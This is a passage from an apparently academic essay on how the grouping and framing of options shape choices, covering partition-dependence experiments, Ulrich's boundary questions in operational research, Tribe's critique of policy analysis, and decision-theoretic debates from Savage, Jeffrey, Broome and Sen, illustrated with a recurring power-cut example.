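Bogard, West and Fox (2026), in *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality*, asked 165 Americans how wealth should ideally be distributed in the United States. Some divided it among fifths of the population. Others also divided it among five groups, but three of the groups were subdivisions of the richest fifth. On average, people gave the richest fifth 27% of the wealth in the first version and 48% in the second.

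An equal split over the five groups would give the richest fifth 20% in the first version and 60% in the second. Here the formula gives possible values for both λ (about 0.5) and the considered view (about 35%). People who seem to accept a high level of inequality may therefore be responding partly to the number of lines on the form.

Grouping also affected factual estimates. When the same participants estimated how much of the country's wealth the richest fifth actually owned, their answers were 28.5 percentage points higher with the second set of groups. Grouping still mattered in another study, where 475 participants saw how much wealth the richer and poorer halves of the country really had before they described their ideal. They gave the richer half 66% when it appeared as two groups and 73% when it appeared as five.

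This matters outside the laboratory because news reports often use unequal groups. Bogard and colleagues found that 74% of 2,958 articles on economic inequality, published in eight leading American newspapers in 2020, compared groups of different sizes, such as the top 1% and everyone else. Journalists probably do this to show how concentrated wealth is, but it can make wealth seem less concentrated, because readers don't allow enough for how few people are in the top group.

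### Replications and failures

Before collecting any data, Li and Feldman registered a plan to repeat three of the 2005 experiments. *Diversification bias and partition dependence* (Li, 2022) reports the results for 607 Americans. Effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in 2005 | Effect in the replication |
|---|---|---|
| Student aid across income brackets | 3.54 | 2.12 |
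| Donations to international and local charities | 1.34 | 0.43 |

In the charity experiment, people had given 21% to an international fund when it was one of five funds on a list, and 55% when the other four were grouped under the heading "local". In a third experiment, people chose wines that the researchers had grouped by country or by grape. The grouping again influenced their choices. Fox and colleagues had reported that the effect was weaker among experienced wine drinkers, but Li did not find this difference.

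The charity result may partly reflect confusion. In the grouped version, participants divided 100% between international and local charities, then divided another 100% among the local ones. A reviewer of the study plan, quoted in Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), suspected that many people would not realise that the second 100% was only the local charities' share of the first. In a related area, researchers had reported that people think an event is more likely if it comes from a large category, but in the eleven studies in *Category size bias*, this effect shrank or disappeared once unclear instructions and other flaws were fixed.

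Some experiments have found no effect of grouping. One of the 2005 studies offered people candies from several bowls and found that they spread their choices more evenly across the bowls than across the kinds of candy. *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice* (Reichelson, Zax and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that did not reliably reproduce this result, though it does not dispute that partition dependence exists.

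In *Developmental change in partition dependent resource allocation behavior* (2020), Williams, Zax and colleagues asked people to share 12 food tokens fairly among four kinds of zoo animal. Two boxes each fed one kind, and a third box fed two. Someone who divided the tokens evenly among the boxes would put eight in the two single-animal boxes, and someone who treated the animals equally would put six. The 80 adults put in an average of 6.16. With five tokens, which can't be divided evenly among either the boxes or the animals, 81 adults again showed no bias towards the single-animal boxes, but 170 children aged 3 to 11 favoured those boxes, especially the younger ones. Adults may have been unaffected by the grouping because "the same for each animal" was an easy rule to apply. The aid experiment had no equally obvious rule for how much a family on $20,000 should get.

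### Do people have settled values for grouping to distort?

These results may mean that people know roughly what they want and that grouping pulls their answers away from it. If so, people with firmer views should be less affected. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. But the failure to replicate the wine result counts against this interpretation. So does the finding that aid recipients were no less affected than other students, although receiving aid doesn't necessarily give someone a firm view about income brackets.

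Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein provide some evidence from decisions about real money in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*. They asked 801 people how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and carried out the choices of ten. Participants first picked a range and then an exact amount. When four of the five ranges were below $2, they gave an average of $2.88, and when four were at or above $2, they gave $3.45. Almost half gave nothing or exactly $5. Among the rest, the gap was much wider ($1.97 compared with $3.43), as we would expect if those who gave nothing or $5 were following a simple rule and ignoring the menu. However, the menu may have influenced who gave those amounts, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone.

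Another interpretation is that many people have no exact figure in mind and work one out when asked. This fits the aid results well, since participants consistently wanted poorer families to get more, and the brackets seem to have determined how much more. Participants may not have decided on amounts beforehand. This would also explain why seeing both tables made so little difference, since neither table conflicted with anything they had already decided. But 95% and 49% are so far apart that it is hard to believe anyone would stand by both after comparing them.

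People may also treat the grouping as information. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that people were more likely to choose an option if a menu listed it separately, even when they could choose only one, so a tendency to spread choices evenly can't explain the result. In one experiment, 82% chose an indoor chore when the menu listed the indoor chores separately, and 44% when it grouped them together. Participants seemed to assume that menus list popular options separately. When they estimated the options' popularity before seeing the menu, the effect fell from 41 percentage points to 29, so inferences about popularity probably explain some of it. Such inferences can't explain much of the result in Xing and colleagues' second experiment, where a digit determined the table.

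In the aid, kidney and wealth studies, each participant saw only one grouping. A better test would have the same person fill in both aid tables on different days, and then ask them to resolve any conflict. If people have settled values, they should reach about the same final figure whichever table they saw first. If they form their values while answering, the order should affect the final figure, or they may have no way to choose between their two answers.

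The influence claim is that grouping can change choices while the objective stays the same. The researchers assigned groupings at random, so the people in each version should have had similar values on average. The results therefore support the claim, at least for people dividing resources in experiments. But if participants worked out the amounts while answering, the grouping helped create part of their objective.

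### Using more than one grouping

An analyst can check for partition dependence by asking the same question with several groupings. If the answers agree, the grouping probably isn't driving them. If they disagree, averaging them can help, but the average still leans towards the equal shares implied by the groupings. In the wealth study, the two answers average 37.5%, and the two equal shares average 40%. An analyst who used only groupings with many lines for the rich would get a higher figure every time. For student aid, the formula gave an impossible answer. No simple calculation can recover what people think in that case, so the people answering have to resolve the conflict themselves. Xing and colleagues found that showing them the alternative is not enough. They probably need to answer both versions and see that their answers conflict.

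It can be better to ask about individuals. If people decide how much aid a student from a family earning $20,000 or $80,000 should receive, the university can multiply each amount by the number of such students and add up the totals for any income brackets. Bogard and colleagues tested a similar remedy by describing a country's wealth in two ways. When they gave each group's share of the total, ratings of how fair the distribution was depended on the grouping. When they gave the average wealth per percentile of the population, the grouping had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

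The results of a written rule can also depend on the grouping, even when nobody makes a biased judgment. Suppose an electricity company must give every area on its list the same number of power cuts. If the list contains districts A and B, each district gets half of the cuts. If someone divides A into three areas and leaves B whole, A gets three-quarters of them. A rule that equalises the average hours without power per household avoids this, because dividing a district on paper doesn't change the number of households in it.

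## Who decides what a problem includes, and is that a moral decision?

A rule that equalises the average hours without power per household covers only the households the electricity company counts. If the company considers only districts A and B, the rule does nothing for a village further along the same line. Someone has to decide how far the problem extends, usually before anyone calculates anything. In the 1960s and 1970s, some researchers began to argue that this decision is partly moral. They worked in operational research, which applies scientific and mathematical methods to practical decisions such as scheduling and stock control.

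### From solving problems to structuring them

Operational research grew out of the work of British and American scientists who helped make military operations more effective during the Second World War. After the war they turned to government and industry. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, say that most of these scientists assumed that society supported their aims, although people no longer agreed on aims as they had in wartime.

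C. West Churchman, one of the field's American founders, was an exception. He wrote in 1968 that improving systems is a problem of "the ethics of whole systems". A change that improves one part of a system may damage another, so Churchman wanted analysts to ask whom the system should benefit and to "sweep in" as many relevant people and ideas as possible.

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber explained why planners cannot simply take a problem as given. A "tame" problem, such as an equation, has a clear statement and a test of whether someone has solved it, but a "wicked" problem, such as poverty or street crime, has neither. ("Wicked" here means tricky, not evil.) Planners who blame street crime on too few police will look for different solutions from those who blame it on too many guns or too few jobs. In a 1967 editorial on Rittel's idea,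 C. West Churchman had already drawn the moral conclusion that an analyst who tames one part of a wicked problem, and lets people believe that the whole is under control, deceives them.

A related failure is to solve the wrong problem. Statisticians already recognised two kinds of error: finding an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. In 1957, the statistician Allyn Kimball added an "error of the third kind", giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Ian Mitroff and Tom Featheringham extended the idea to problem solving in general in 1974. Russell Ackoff, a colleague of Churchman's, told a story about an office manager whose tenants complained about slow lifts. Engineers proposed expensive new machinery, but a psychologist suggested putting mirrors in the lobby to give people something to look at. The complaints stopped, but the tenants still waited just as long, so whether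 the mirrors solved the right problem depends on whose problem it was.

In the 1970s and 1980s, critics in Britain complained that operational research served only organisations that could pay for it. Researchers there developed problem structuring methods, which help people with different views work out what the problem is before anyone builds a model. These methods have not displaced the older, mainstream approach. Ormerod and Ulrich cite a survey of work on environmental management and sustainable development in which more than 90% of the reports used that approach.

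Ormerod and Ulrich also describe a dispute in which the answer depended on where people drew the boundary. In the 1980s, the British Coal Corporation wanted to close mines that were losing money. The figures below are invented, but the adjustments are among those they describe.

| What the calculation covers | Yearly gain from closing the mine (£ million) |
|---|---|
| The mine's own accounts | 10 |
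| The same, without depreciation (4) and head-office costs that would continue anyway (3) | 3 |
| The same, with unemployment benefits and lost local taxes (5) | −2 |

None of these rows includes the miners' distress or the loss of jobs their children might have had. But widening the boundary further does not necessarily help the miners. The government argued that if it accepted such social costs as a reason to keep mines open, it would have to support other declining industries too, at the expense of more productive ones. The corporation's operational researchers disagreed among themselves about the closures, though most sympathised with the miners.

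Analysts can also treat the boundary as somebody else's responsibility. Ormerod and Ulrich quote Tom Koch, who asked speakers at a conference session on health care what their work meant to them as citizens. They usually replied that they didn't know, because "it's not in the study's parameters".

### Ulrich's twelve questions

In the 1980s, Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist and philosopher who had studied with Churchman, developed a way to examine such parameters. His *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)* defines boundary judgments as those that determine which observations and values count as relevant. People make these judgments whether or not they mean to.

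Boundaries, facts and values form what Ulrich calls an "eternal triangle", because a change in any of them can change the other two. Suppose a power company widens its boundary to include what happens inside customers' homes. It may then learn that a customer's ventilator has a battery that lasts four hours. This fact affects the company's values, since a five-hour cut now seems much worse than a three-hour one. The company then has a reason to widen the boundary again, perhaps to include the nurses who check the batteries. Ulrich advises people to deliberately reconsider each of the three in light of the other two.

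He provides twelve questions to guide this, three for each of four sources of influence on a plan. For each source, the first question identifies people, the second covers their main concern, and the third covers a difficulty this concern raises.

| Source | People | Concern | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 1. Whose interests does the plan serve? | 2. What is its purpose? | 3. What is the measure of improvement? |
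| Power | 4. Who can change that measure? | 5. Which resources do they control? | 6. Which conditions of success do they not control? |
| Knowledge | 7. Who counts as an expert? | 8. What kinds of expertise count? | 9. What do people rely on to guarantee success? |
| Legitimacy | 10. Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | 11. What frees those people from the assumptions of the planners? | 12. Which worldview prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? |

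Ulrich recommends asking each question twice, once about how things are and once about how they ought to be. The "is" answers describe the assumptions at work in the plan, and the "ought" answers show the standpoint of the person judging it. Any difference between the two is an unresolved boundary issue. Keeney starts by asking clients what they want to achieve, but Ulrich first asks who the client is and who it should be.

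People outside the planning team can use the questions to challenge its plan without having to prove the experts wrong. A resident who knows nothing about electrical engineering can ask whether a plan assumes that everyone can manage for six hours without power. If it does, the engineers have to defend that assumption, and their technical knowledge gives them no special authority to do so. Ulrich therefore holds that experts and lay people are equals in debates about boundary judgments.

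### What the questions add to the power cut

The table applies five of Ulrich's questions to the version of the power cut with one ventilator user in each district, where the only actions are cutting A and cutting B. The "ought" answers are examples, and other people might answer differently.

| Question | Is | Ought to be | State to add | Action to add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose interests? | The utility's owners and bill payers | Everyone who depends on the supply | Which homes have a ventilator | Warn those homes before a cut |
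| 5. Which resources? | The switches for A and B | Agreements with large customers as well | Whether the factory is running | Pay the factory to use less |
| 6. What is outside the utility's control? | The shortage and everything about it | The shortage, but not the preparations for it | Tomorrow's forecast | Deliver spare batteries today |
| 8. What expertise? | Electrical engineering | The experience of ventilator users and nurses as well | Hours of battery left | Switch the cut from A to B partway through |
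| 10. Who speaks for those not involved? | Nobody | A patients' group and the factory's workers | Whether workers would lose wages | Compensate the workers |

The answer to question 8 can change the decision. Suppose the shortage lasts six hours, each ventilator has a four-hour battery, and the cost of a cut is proportional to its length. Cutting A for the first three hours costs 5 and cutting B for the other three costs 6, for a total of 11, and neither ventilator stops. This is cheaper than paying the factory 14, and better than cutting A for all six hours whenever the penalty h is above 1. The option depends on the batteries, which a ventilator user would know about and an engineer might not.

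The answer to question 10 casts doubt on whether paying the factory is harmless. The payment hurts nobody in the model, but hourly workers at a real factory might lose a shift.

In 1998, Gerald Midgley, Isaac Munlo and Mandy Brown published an example of how boundary questions can be used. They had agreed to study how planners could use information from assessments of older people's housing needs. By asking interviewees who else and what else to consider, they widened the project to include how agencies worked together and how older people could influence services. They proposed new arrangements for cooperation between agencies as well as better use of information. However, this is the researchers' own account of a single project, and another team might have widened the project without Ulrich's questions.

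In a comment on Ulrich's *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, a former master's student reported that interviewees liked the ideas but found the questions wordy and hard to apply. Ulrich replied that the short versions are enough for most people once they understand what each question is for.

Ulrich defines boundary judgments so broadly that they include oversights. If planners agree that something is important but overlook it through ignorance or error, he says they have in effect excluded it. By this definition, misreading a meter could be a boundary judgment, though it need not be a moral decision. Leaving the colour of the board out of a chess program isn't a moral decision either, because nobody has an interest in the colour. A boundary judgment seems to become a moral decision when it affects whose interests the decision maker considers, even if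 they don't realise this at the time.

### Does analysis itself favour some values?

In posing his questions, Ulrich assumes that people can correct an analysis by changing what goes into it. Laurence Tribe, an American legal scholar, doubted this in *Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?* (1972). He argued that the form of techniques such as cost-benefit analysis favours some values over others. Analysts compare options by their results, so the way people reach a decision counts only if it changes the results. Analysts also tend to convert everything into one unit, which works better for efficiency than for rights or community ties.

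For example, a power company might cut off district A because A lost a fair draw, or because the manager's friends live in district B. The cost and the number of hours without power are the same, so both decisions score the same in a table of results, though the residents of A would probably not regard them as equivalent.

Defenders of policy analysis reply that the method is neutral and that any such omission is the user's mistake. In a later essay, *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1976), Tribe largely accepted that the method is neutral. He conceded that nothing in its logic prevents analysts from taking account of intangible values, including procedural fairness. One way is "shadow pricing", in which the analyst states the value as a constraint, such as "no ventilator may stop", and calculates the cost of respecting it. The people responsible then decide whether the value justifies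 the cost.

If the utility can only cut a district for all six hours or pay the factory, the constraint raises the lowest cost from 10 to 14, so its shadow price is 4. If the utility can also switch the cut from A to B halfway through, the shadow price is only 1. Leaving out that one action makes the same constraint look four times as costly. A shadow price can therefore fairly measure the cost of respecting a value only if somebody has looked for low-cost ways to respect it.

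Tribe still thought that analysis distorts values in practice. Clients and courts want conclusions that look objective, so analysts are under pressure to drop whatever is hard to measure. Analysts also focus on the concerns of the people who hire them, which leaves out future generations and any value that many people hold but nobody holds strongly enough to pay for a study.

Tribe's main example was Los Angeles County's decision to plant more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a road where the soil was too shallow for real ones. If plastic trees satisfy people's desires equally well, an analysis based on those desires gives no reason to prefer real trees. Tribe argued that even people who feel an obligation to nature learn to present it as a human preference. Someone who wants to save a wilderness for the sake of its wildlife ends up talking about how much future hikers will enjoy it.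 He feared that this way of talking would gradually erode the sense of obligation that prompted the effort.

Tribe illustrated this psychological claim but did not test it. A later field experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini offers some indirect support. When Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. The parents may have come to see lateness as something they could buy. But a fine is an actual price, and an analyst's estimate might not affect people the same way.

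Refusing to compare values has risks too. Arup (1982), in *Soft Values, Policy Analysis and the Legal Process*, agrees that rushing to find a common unit can downgrade values that are hard to measure. But he thinks decision makers are more likely to ignore these values if analysts treat them as impossible to compare. He adds that analysis can expose hidden motives, as it did in some Australian hydroelectric projects where part of the benefit was prestige for the authority that ran them.

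The reply that only users err is weaker if most users err in the same direction. Socolow's *Failures of Discourse*, a study of the dispute over a proposed dam on the Delaware River, has a section headed "Analyses are not about what people care about". A technique can have room for a value and still make it easy to overlook, much as people underestimated missing causes when a fault tree covered them only with "all other problems". Tribe's concession undermines the claim that analysis must exclude certain values, but analysts who use these techniques may still tend to give those values too little weight.

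### Choosing a problem for software

Teams that build software also decide what a problem includes. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, describes how this happens, based on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team. One project was for a business that supplied car dealers with leads, meaning the details of people who might buy a car but needed special financing because of poor credit. The business wanted to identify better leads, but that goal left open what the team should predict. The team considered predicting whether a dealer would finance a given person, but had trouble getting the data and turned to predicting credit scores.

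Predicting dealers' decisions may reproduce their prejudices, whereas predicting credit scores may penalise people who have rarely borrowed. A fairness test on the finished model might compare its error rates for different groups, but it would not show that the team could have predicted something else. Passi and Barocas found that the team decided what to predict by negotiating over data and business needs, and rarely discussed the moral implications explicitly.

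In the same year, Andrew Selbst and colleagues criticised fairness research itself in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They described five "traps" that researchers fall into when they leave social context out of a model. In the framing trap, researchers fail to model the whole system that they want to be fair. Suppose a bail algorithm recommends release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges follow those recommendations 90% of the time for one group and 70% for the other, and detain everyone else, they release 54% of the first group and 42% of the second. Researchers who tested only the algorithm's recommendations for equal treatment would miss this difference in the court's decisions. Selbst and colleagues also warned against assuming that the solution must be technical, because that assumption can hide options such as the reminders and transport in the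 earlier bail example.

Public bodies have since started to ask for more of this information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has a "map" stage in which organisations describe a system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires public bodies and some companies to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights. These measures make boundary judgments easier to see, but the organisation usually still makes those judgments.

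Developers increasingly consult the people their systems affect. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed such projects in 2023 and found that participants mostly gave input on limited aspects of a design. Few had much say in whether to build the system or what it was for. In Ulrich's terms, developers sought participants' expertise (question 8) but kept control over the system's purpose (question 2) and the role of decision-maker (question 4).

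### Who chooses the people to consult?

One objection to consultation is that someone has to choose whom to consult. Ulrich acknowledges that this choice is itself a boundary judgment and needs the same criticism as any other. He suggests that earlier steps in the process will provide a tentative list of people, but the results of those steps depend on who carries them out.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin identified a similar circle in democratic theory in 2007. It seems fair that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, but who is affected depends on which options are being considered, and those options depend on who has a say. While the utility is choosing between A and B, the factory's workers have no stake in the decision. They gain one when somebody suggests paying the factory to use less power, which they might have known from the start was possible.

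The utility can reduce this problem by repeatedly asking the people it consults whom else it should ask, and by checking whom each new option would affect. Each round may reveal an omission but can't prove that the list is complete, and deciding when to stop is another boundary judgment.

Ulrich does not claim to escape this regress. He says no theory or method can identify the right boundaries. People can use his questions to see what they and others are assuming, but which boundaries to act on is a matter of legitimacy that democratic institutions should decide.

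This is a reasonable answer when people disagree about something like the mine. Nobody can calculate whether its closure should count against the coal corporation or against the whole country, and an elected government has a better claim to decide than an accountant. It also gives people who were left out a way to object.

A legitimate procedure can still produce a wrong decision. Suppose 10,000 residents vote on whether to pay the factory 14 or cut district A for 10. Everyone knows about the ventilator user in A, and everyone except that user votes for the cheaper cut. Most people would think the user has grounds for complaint even if the votes were counted fairly. If they are right, legitimacy is not all that matters.

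Ulrich could reply that the vote was not legitimate, because question 11 is about what protects those affected from the assumptions of those in charge. Ormerod and Ulrich also propose a moral test of whether we could justify a decision from the point of view of everyone who has to live with its consequences. The vote fails that test, but then we are condemning the decision with a test that rests on a moral principle, that the interests of everyone affected count. No procedure can supply that principle, because people need it to judge whether a procedure is fair.

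So Ulrich's answer is incomplete, though he can consistently say that no method finds the right boundary and that some boundaries are wrong. There may be no correct view about whether the utility should consider the factory workers' lost wages or the revenue of the café where they eat lunch. But a boundary that leaves out someone the decision could kill is much harder to defend, whoever approved it.

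A legitimate decision about the boundary also takes time, which a control room doesn't have during a shortage. If software picks the cuts within milliseconds, people have to debate the boundary when they decide what the software will record and control, and reopen the debate when someone left out complains.

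## Would a fine enough description of outcomes remove the problem?

The models in the earlier examples leave something out, such as a ventilator user, a factory or a village. A natural reply is that they do so only because they are rough approximations. On this view, a model that described every outcome in full would leave nothing out, and we would only have to decide how good each outcome is.

### Small worlds

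Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory uses the table of acts, states and outcomes, did not think anyone could work with a model that detailed, because they would have to plan for every contingency in their life before making any choice. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) quotes him as calling it "preposterous" to use the theory outside a "small world", a simplified model that ignores most distinctions.

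In one of Savage's examples, a man can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his money. The simplest model treats these as three certain outcomes. But how much he enjoys the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he may regret buying any car if someone in his family falls ill. A larger model that includes these possibilities treats owning the convertible as a gamble, and the outcomes in that model are usually gambles too.

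A small model can therefore be consistent and still lead to a different choice than a larger one. Suppose a utility company can cut off district A now, at a cost of 10, or wait. If it waits, there is a 75% chance that the shortage will worsen and force it to cut off district B, which costs 12 on an average evening. Waiting seems to have an expected cost of 0.75 × 12 = 9, so it looks better than cutting off A.

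The model can also include the weather. The shortage gets worse only if the evening turns cold, and cutting B costs 15 on a cold evening and 3 on a mild one. The average over all evenings is still 12, but the utility never has to cut B on a mild evening. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, and the utility should cut A now.

Savage worked out when a small model agrees with a larger one. He thought misleading small models were probably rare, but admitted he had no practical way to detect them. Some problems fit a small world better than others. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer that wants to use as little tin as possible in a can with one designing an aircraft's flight controls. The first can safely claim to have the best design, but the second faces conditions too complex and uncertain for that.

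Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct small worlds rather than find them. On this view, calculating expected utility is arguing by analogy, comparing a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of pure chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and it is probably better for tomorrow's demand for electricity, where a power company has years of records, than for the effects of an unprecedented blackout.

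### Jeffrey's theory

The small model of the shortage went wrong because it gave "B loses power" the same value wherever it occurred. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that avoids this in *The Logic of Decision*. As Skyrms (1990) explains, Savage separates acts, states and consequences, whereas Jeffrey assigns both probabilities and values to propositions of a single kind, such as "the utility waits" or "district B loses power". Jeffrey calls the value of a proposition its desirability. The desirability of an act A is

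Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · Des(A and Sᵢ),

where P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of Sᵢ if the agent does A. The possibilities S₁, S₂ and so on can be any partition. In the shortage, "the utility waits and the shortage gets worse" has a desirability of −15, because every such evening is cold. A table with no column for the weather then gives the right answer, as long as someone enters −15 instead of −12.

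The desirability of a group is the average desirability of its members, weighted by their probabilities, so splitting or merging groups changes nothing. Philosophers call this partition invariance. We can check it with the example of the two engineers who disagreed about which district to cut because they listed the neighbourhoods differently. Suppose the ventilator user is equally likely to be in A or B, and the penalty h for cutting them off is 10.

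| Possibilities listed | Desirability of cutting A |
|---|---|
| One line for each district | ½ × (−20) + ½ × (−10) = −15 |
| Three neighbourhoods in A, one line for B | 3 × ⅙ × (−20) + ½ × (−10) = −15 |

Cutting B comes to −17 with either list, so both engineers should cut A. The second engineer mistakenly gave every line a probability of a quarter, when A's three neighbourhoods should have had a combined probability of a half.

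Jeffrey used nuclear disarmament to show how a bad choice of states can mislead people. The values below are invented.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −90 | 10 |

Dominance reasoning recommends an act that is better in every state. Here it recommends disarming, which is better by 10 whether there is war or peace. This reasoning fails if disarming makes war more likely. Suppose the probability of war is 10% if the country keeps its weapons and 40% if it disarms. Jeffrey's formula then gives −10 for keeping the weapons and −30 for disarming.

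The argument also fails if we choose states that don't depend on what the country does. Suppose there is a 10% chance of war whatever it does, a 60% chance of peace whatever it does, and a 30% chance that war will come only if it disarms. In the third state, disarming scores −90 and keeping the weapons scores 0, so disarming is no longer better in every state. Jeffrey's formula still gives −10 for keeping the weapons and −30 for disarming. This doesn't show that countries should keep their weapons, since the real probabilities may be quite different.

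Critics object that P(Sᵢ | A) can be high because A is a sign of Sᵢ rather than a cause. Causal decision theorists have changed the formula to deal with this, and Aronowitz notes that at least one of them, James Joyce, kept partition invariance.

### What the theory asks of an agent

Partition invariance holds only if the value of each group is the probability-weighted average of the values of the possibilities in it, down to the finest differences that matter to the agent. As in the power-plant model, the number of combinations of facts soon becomes enormous, and here each one needs a probability and a desirability. Aronowitz accepts that the division of possibilities may not matter for an ideal agent, and limits the argument about values to agents that, like people and machines, can't do all this computation.

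For an ideal agent, partition invariance ensures that regrouping the states doesn't change the value of an act, but someone still has to say what the acts are. Skyrms points out that applying Jeffrey's theory means identifying a set of propositions that the agent can make true at will. A utility could evaluate its two cuts perfectly and never consider paying the factory.

Even with a complete description of every possibility, an ideal agent would need to know how good each one is. Schwarz writes the desirability of an act A as Σ V(w) · P(w | A), where each w is a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be, and V(w) is its basic value. These worlds leave out no detail, but any two of them differ in some way. Most of the differences don't matter, and deciding which ones do requires a value judgment.

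### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with a man called Maurice, whose case Mamou (2018) reconstructs step by step in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, and visiting Rome over mountaineering. But he chooses mountaineering over staying at home.

These preferences go round in a circle, so they violate transitivity. Maurice could reply that "staying at home" covers two different outcomes. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, but nobody thinks him a coward for turning down Rome. When "home" is split in two, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

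1. Home, having refused Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having refused mountaineering

Broome worries that anyone could use this defence. If the description of every outcome includes what the person refused, each outcome comes up in only one choice, so no set of choices can form a circle and nothing anyone does can violate transitivity. Suppose a utility's managers would rather cut A than B, rather cut B than pay the factory, and rather pay the factory than cut A. They may simply be confused, but they could claim that "cutting A" means something different each time.

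Broome therefore proposes that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Perhaps cowardice is such a difference, but the color of the shirt Maurice wears at home presumably isn't. So we have to judge what is worth caring about before we can list the outcomes.

This judgment affects how the utility should describe its conduct. Residents of A have more grounds for complaint if the utility could have paid the factory than if it had no alternative. By Broome's test, these seem to be different outcomes. An outage record that gives only the district and the number of hours has the same entry for both.

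Treating every difference, however small, as a different outcome doesn't avoid the judgment. Broome also allows this approach, but he then needs rules that require people to be indifferent between some outcomes, such as the two shirts, so the judgment is still needed to rank the outcomes, though no longer to list them.

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, rejects a view inspired by David Hume, that reason requires people's preferences to be consistent but never condemns a single preference on its own. He argues that if no preference is irrational in itself, people can always split outcomes into finer ones until their choices are consistent, so consistency places no limit on what they do. Mamou disagrees. On Mamou's account, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already captures everything relevant to the agent, so judging whether the description is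 legitimate requires a separate theory of representation.

James Dreier's less demanding test is to ask Maurice whether he cares about what he is refusing. If he does, he can split "home" in two. If he doesn't, or if he hadn't noticed the circle, his preferences are irrational. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) also think the agent's actual preferences are a better guide than reasons an observer could supply, because those reasons may not be the agent's own. They add that it can be hard to find out how an agent distinguishes outcomes.

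The two tests can give different results for the power cut. By Broome's test, a cut that stops a ventilator and one that doesn't are different outcomes no matter who is choosing, because it is rational to prefer the one that doesn't. Dreier's test lets a company that doesn't care about the difference record them as the same outcome. His test suits a theory of consistent choice, but it allows the company to describe its outcomes completely, by its own standards, without mentioning the people it harms.

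### The last apple

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave similar examples in which a person's choice depends on what else is available, which economists call menu dependence. In one, a polite guest takes an apple from a basket of two, but leaves it for someone else if it is the only one. This violates a basic condition of consistency, that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it from a shorter menu that includes it. No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "no apple" can explain both choices.

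In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea at an acquaintance's home but would decline if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Baccelli and Mongin explain that menus can matter for different reasons. Under a rule of politeness, what is polite depends on the options available, whereas in this example the visitor learns something new about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine.

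A finer description can again remove the inconsistency. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" are different outcomes, so the guest never reverses a preference. Baccelli and Mongin call this solution trivial, because the consistency condition holds only because it no longer has anything to apply to. They would prefer a theory that predicts the polite choice, and they discuss one by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura. It adds a rule that forbids certain options on each menu, then applies a modified version of the usual theory to the remaining options. They think this is an improvement, but find that the consistency condition still holds only trivially.

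New descriptions can also be selective. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle in which an urn contains 100 numbered balls and prizes are in millions of francs.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble 2 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Gamble 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2 but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Expected utility theory rules out this combination because gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other on balls 12–100, as do gambles 3 and 4. Only the first eleven balls should therefore affect either choice, and on those balls the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is the same as the choice between gambles 3 and 4.

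*Counterfactual Desirability* describes a common defence, which holds that winning nothing in gamble 2 is worse because the person could have had a prize for certain, so "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from plain "nothing". But Baccelli and Mongin point out that someone who picks gamble 1 may also feel regret if one of the first ten balls comes up, since gamble 2 would have paid 500. The defence includes regret only where this supports its conclusion. If we include it everywhere, the result depends on how strong each regret is.

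### Annapurna's three labourers

Sen also studied how much a moral principle depends on the information it takes into account. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he tells a parable about Annapurna, who wants someone to clear up her garden. Three unemployed labourers, Dinu, Bishanno and Rogini, want the job. She can hire only one of them, and each would do the same work for the same pay.

| If the only difference she knows of is that | She has a reason to hire | What the reason appeals to |
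|---|---|---|
| Dinu is the poorest | Dinu | Income |
| Bishanno has recently become poor and is the unhappiest | Bishanno | Happiness |
| Rogini has a chronic illness that the money could help her cure | Rogini | Quality of life and freedom |

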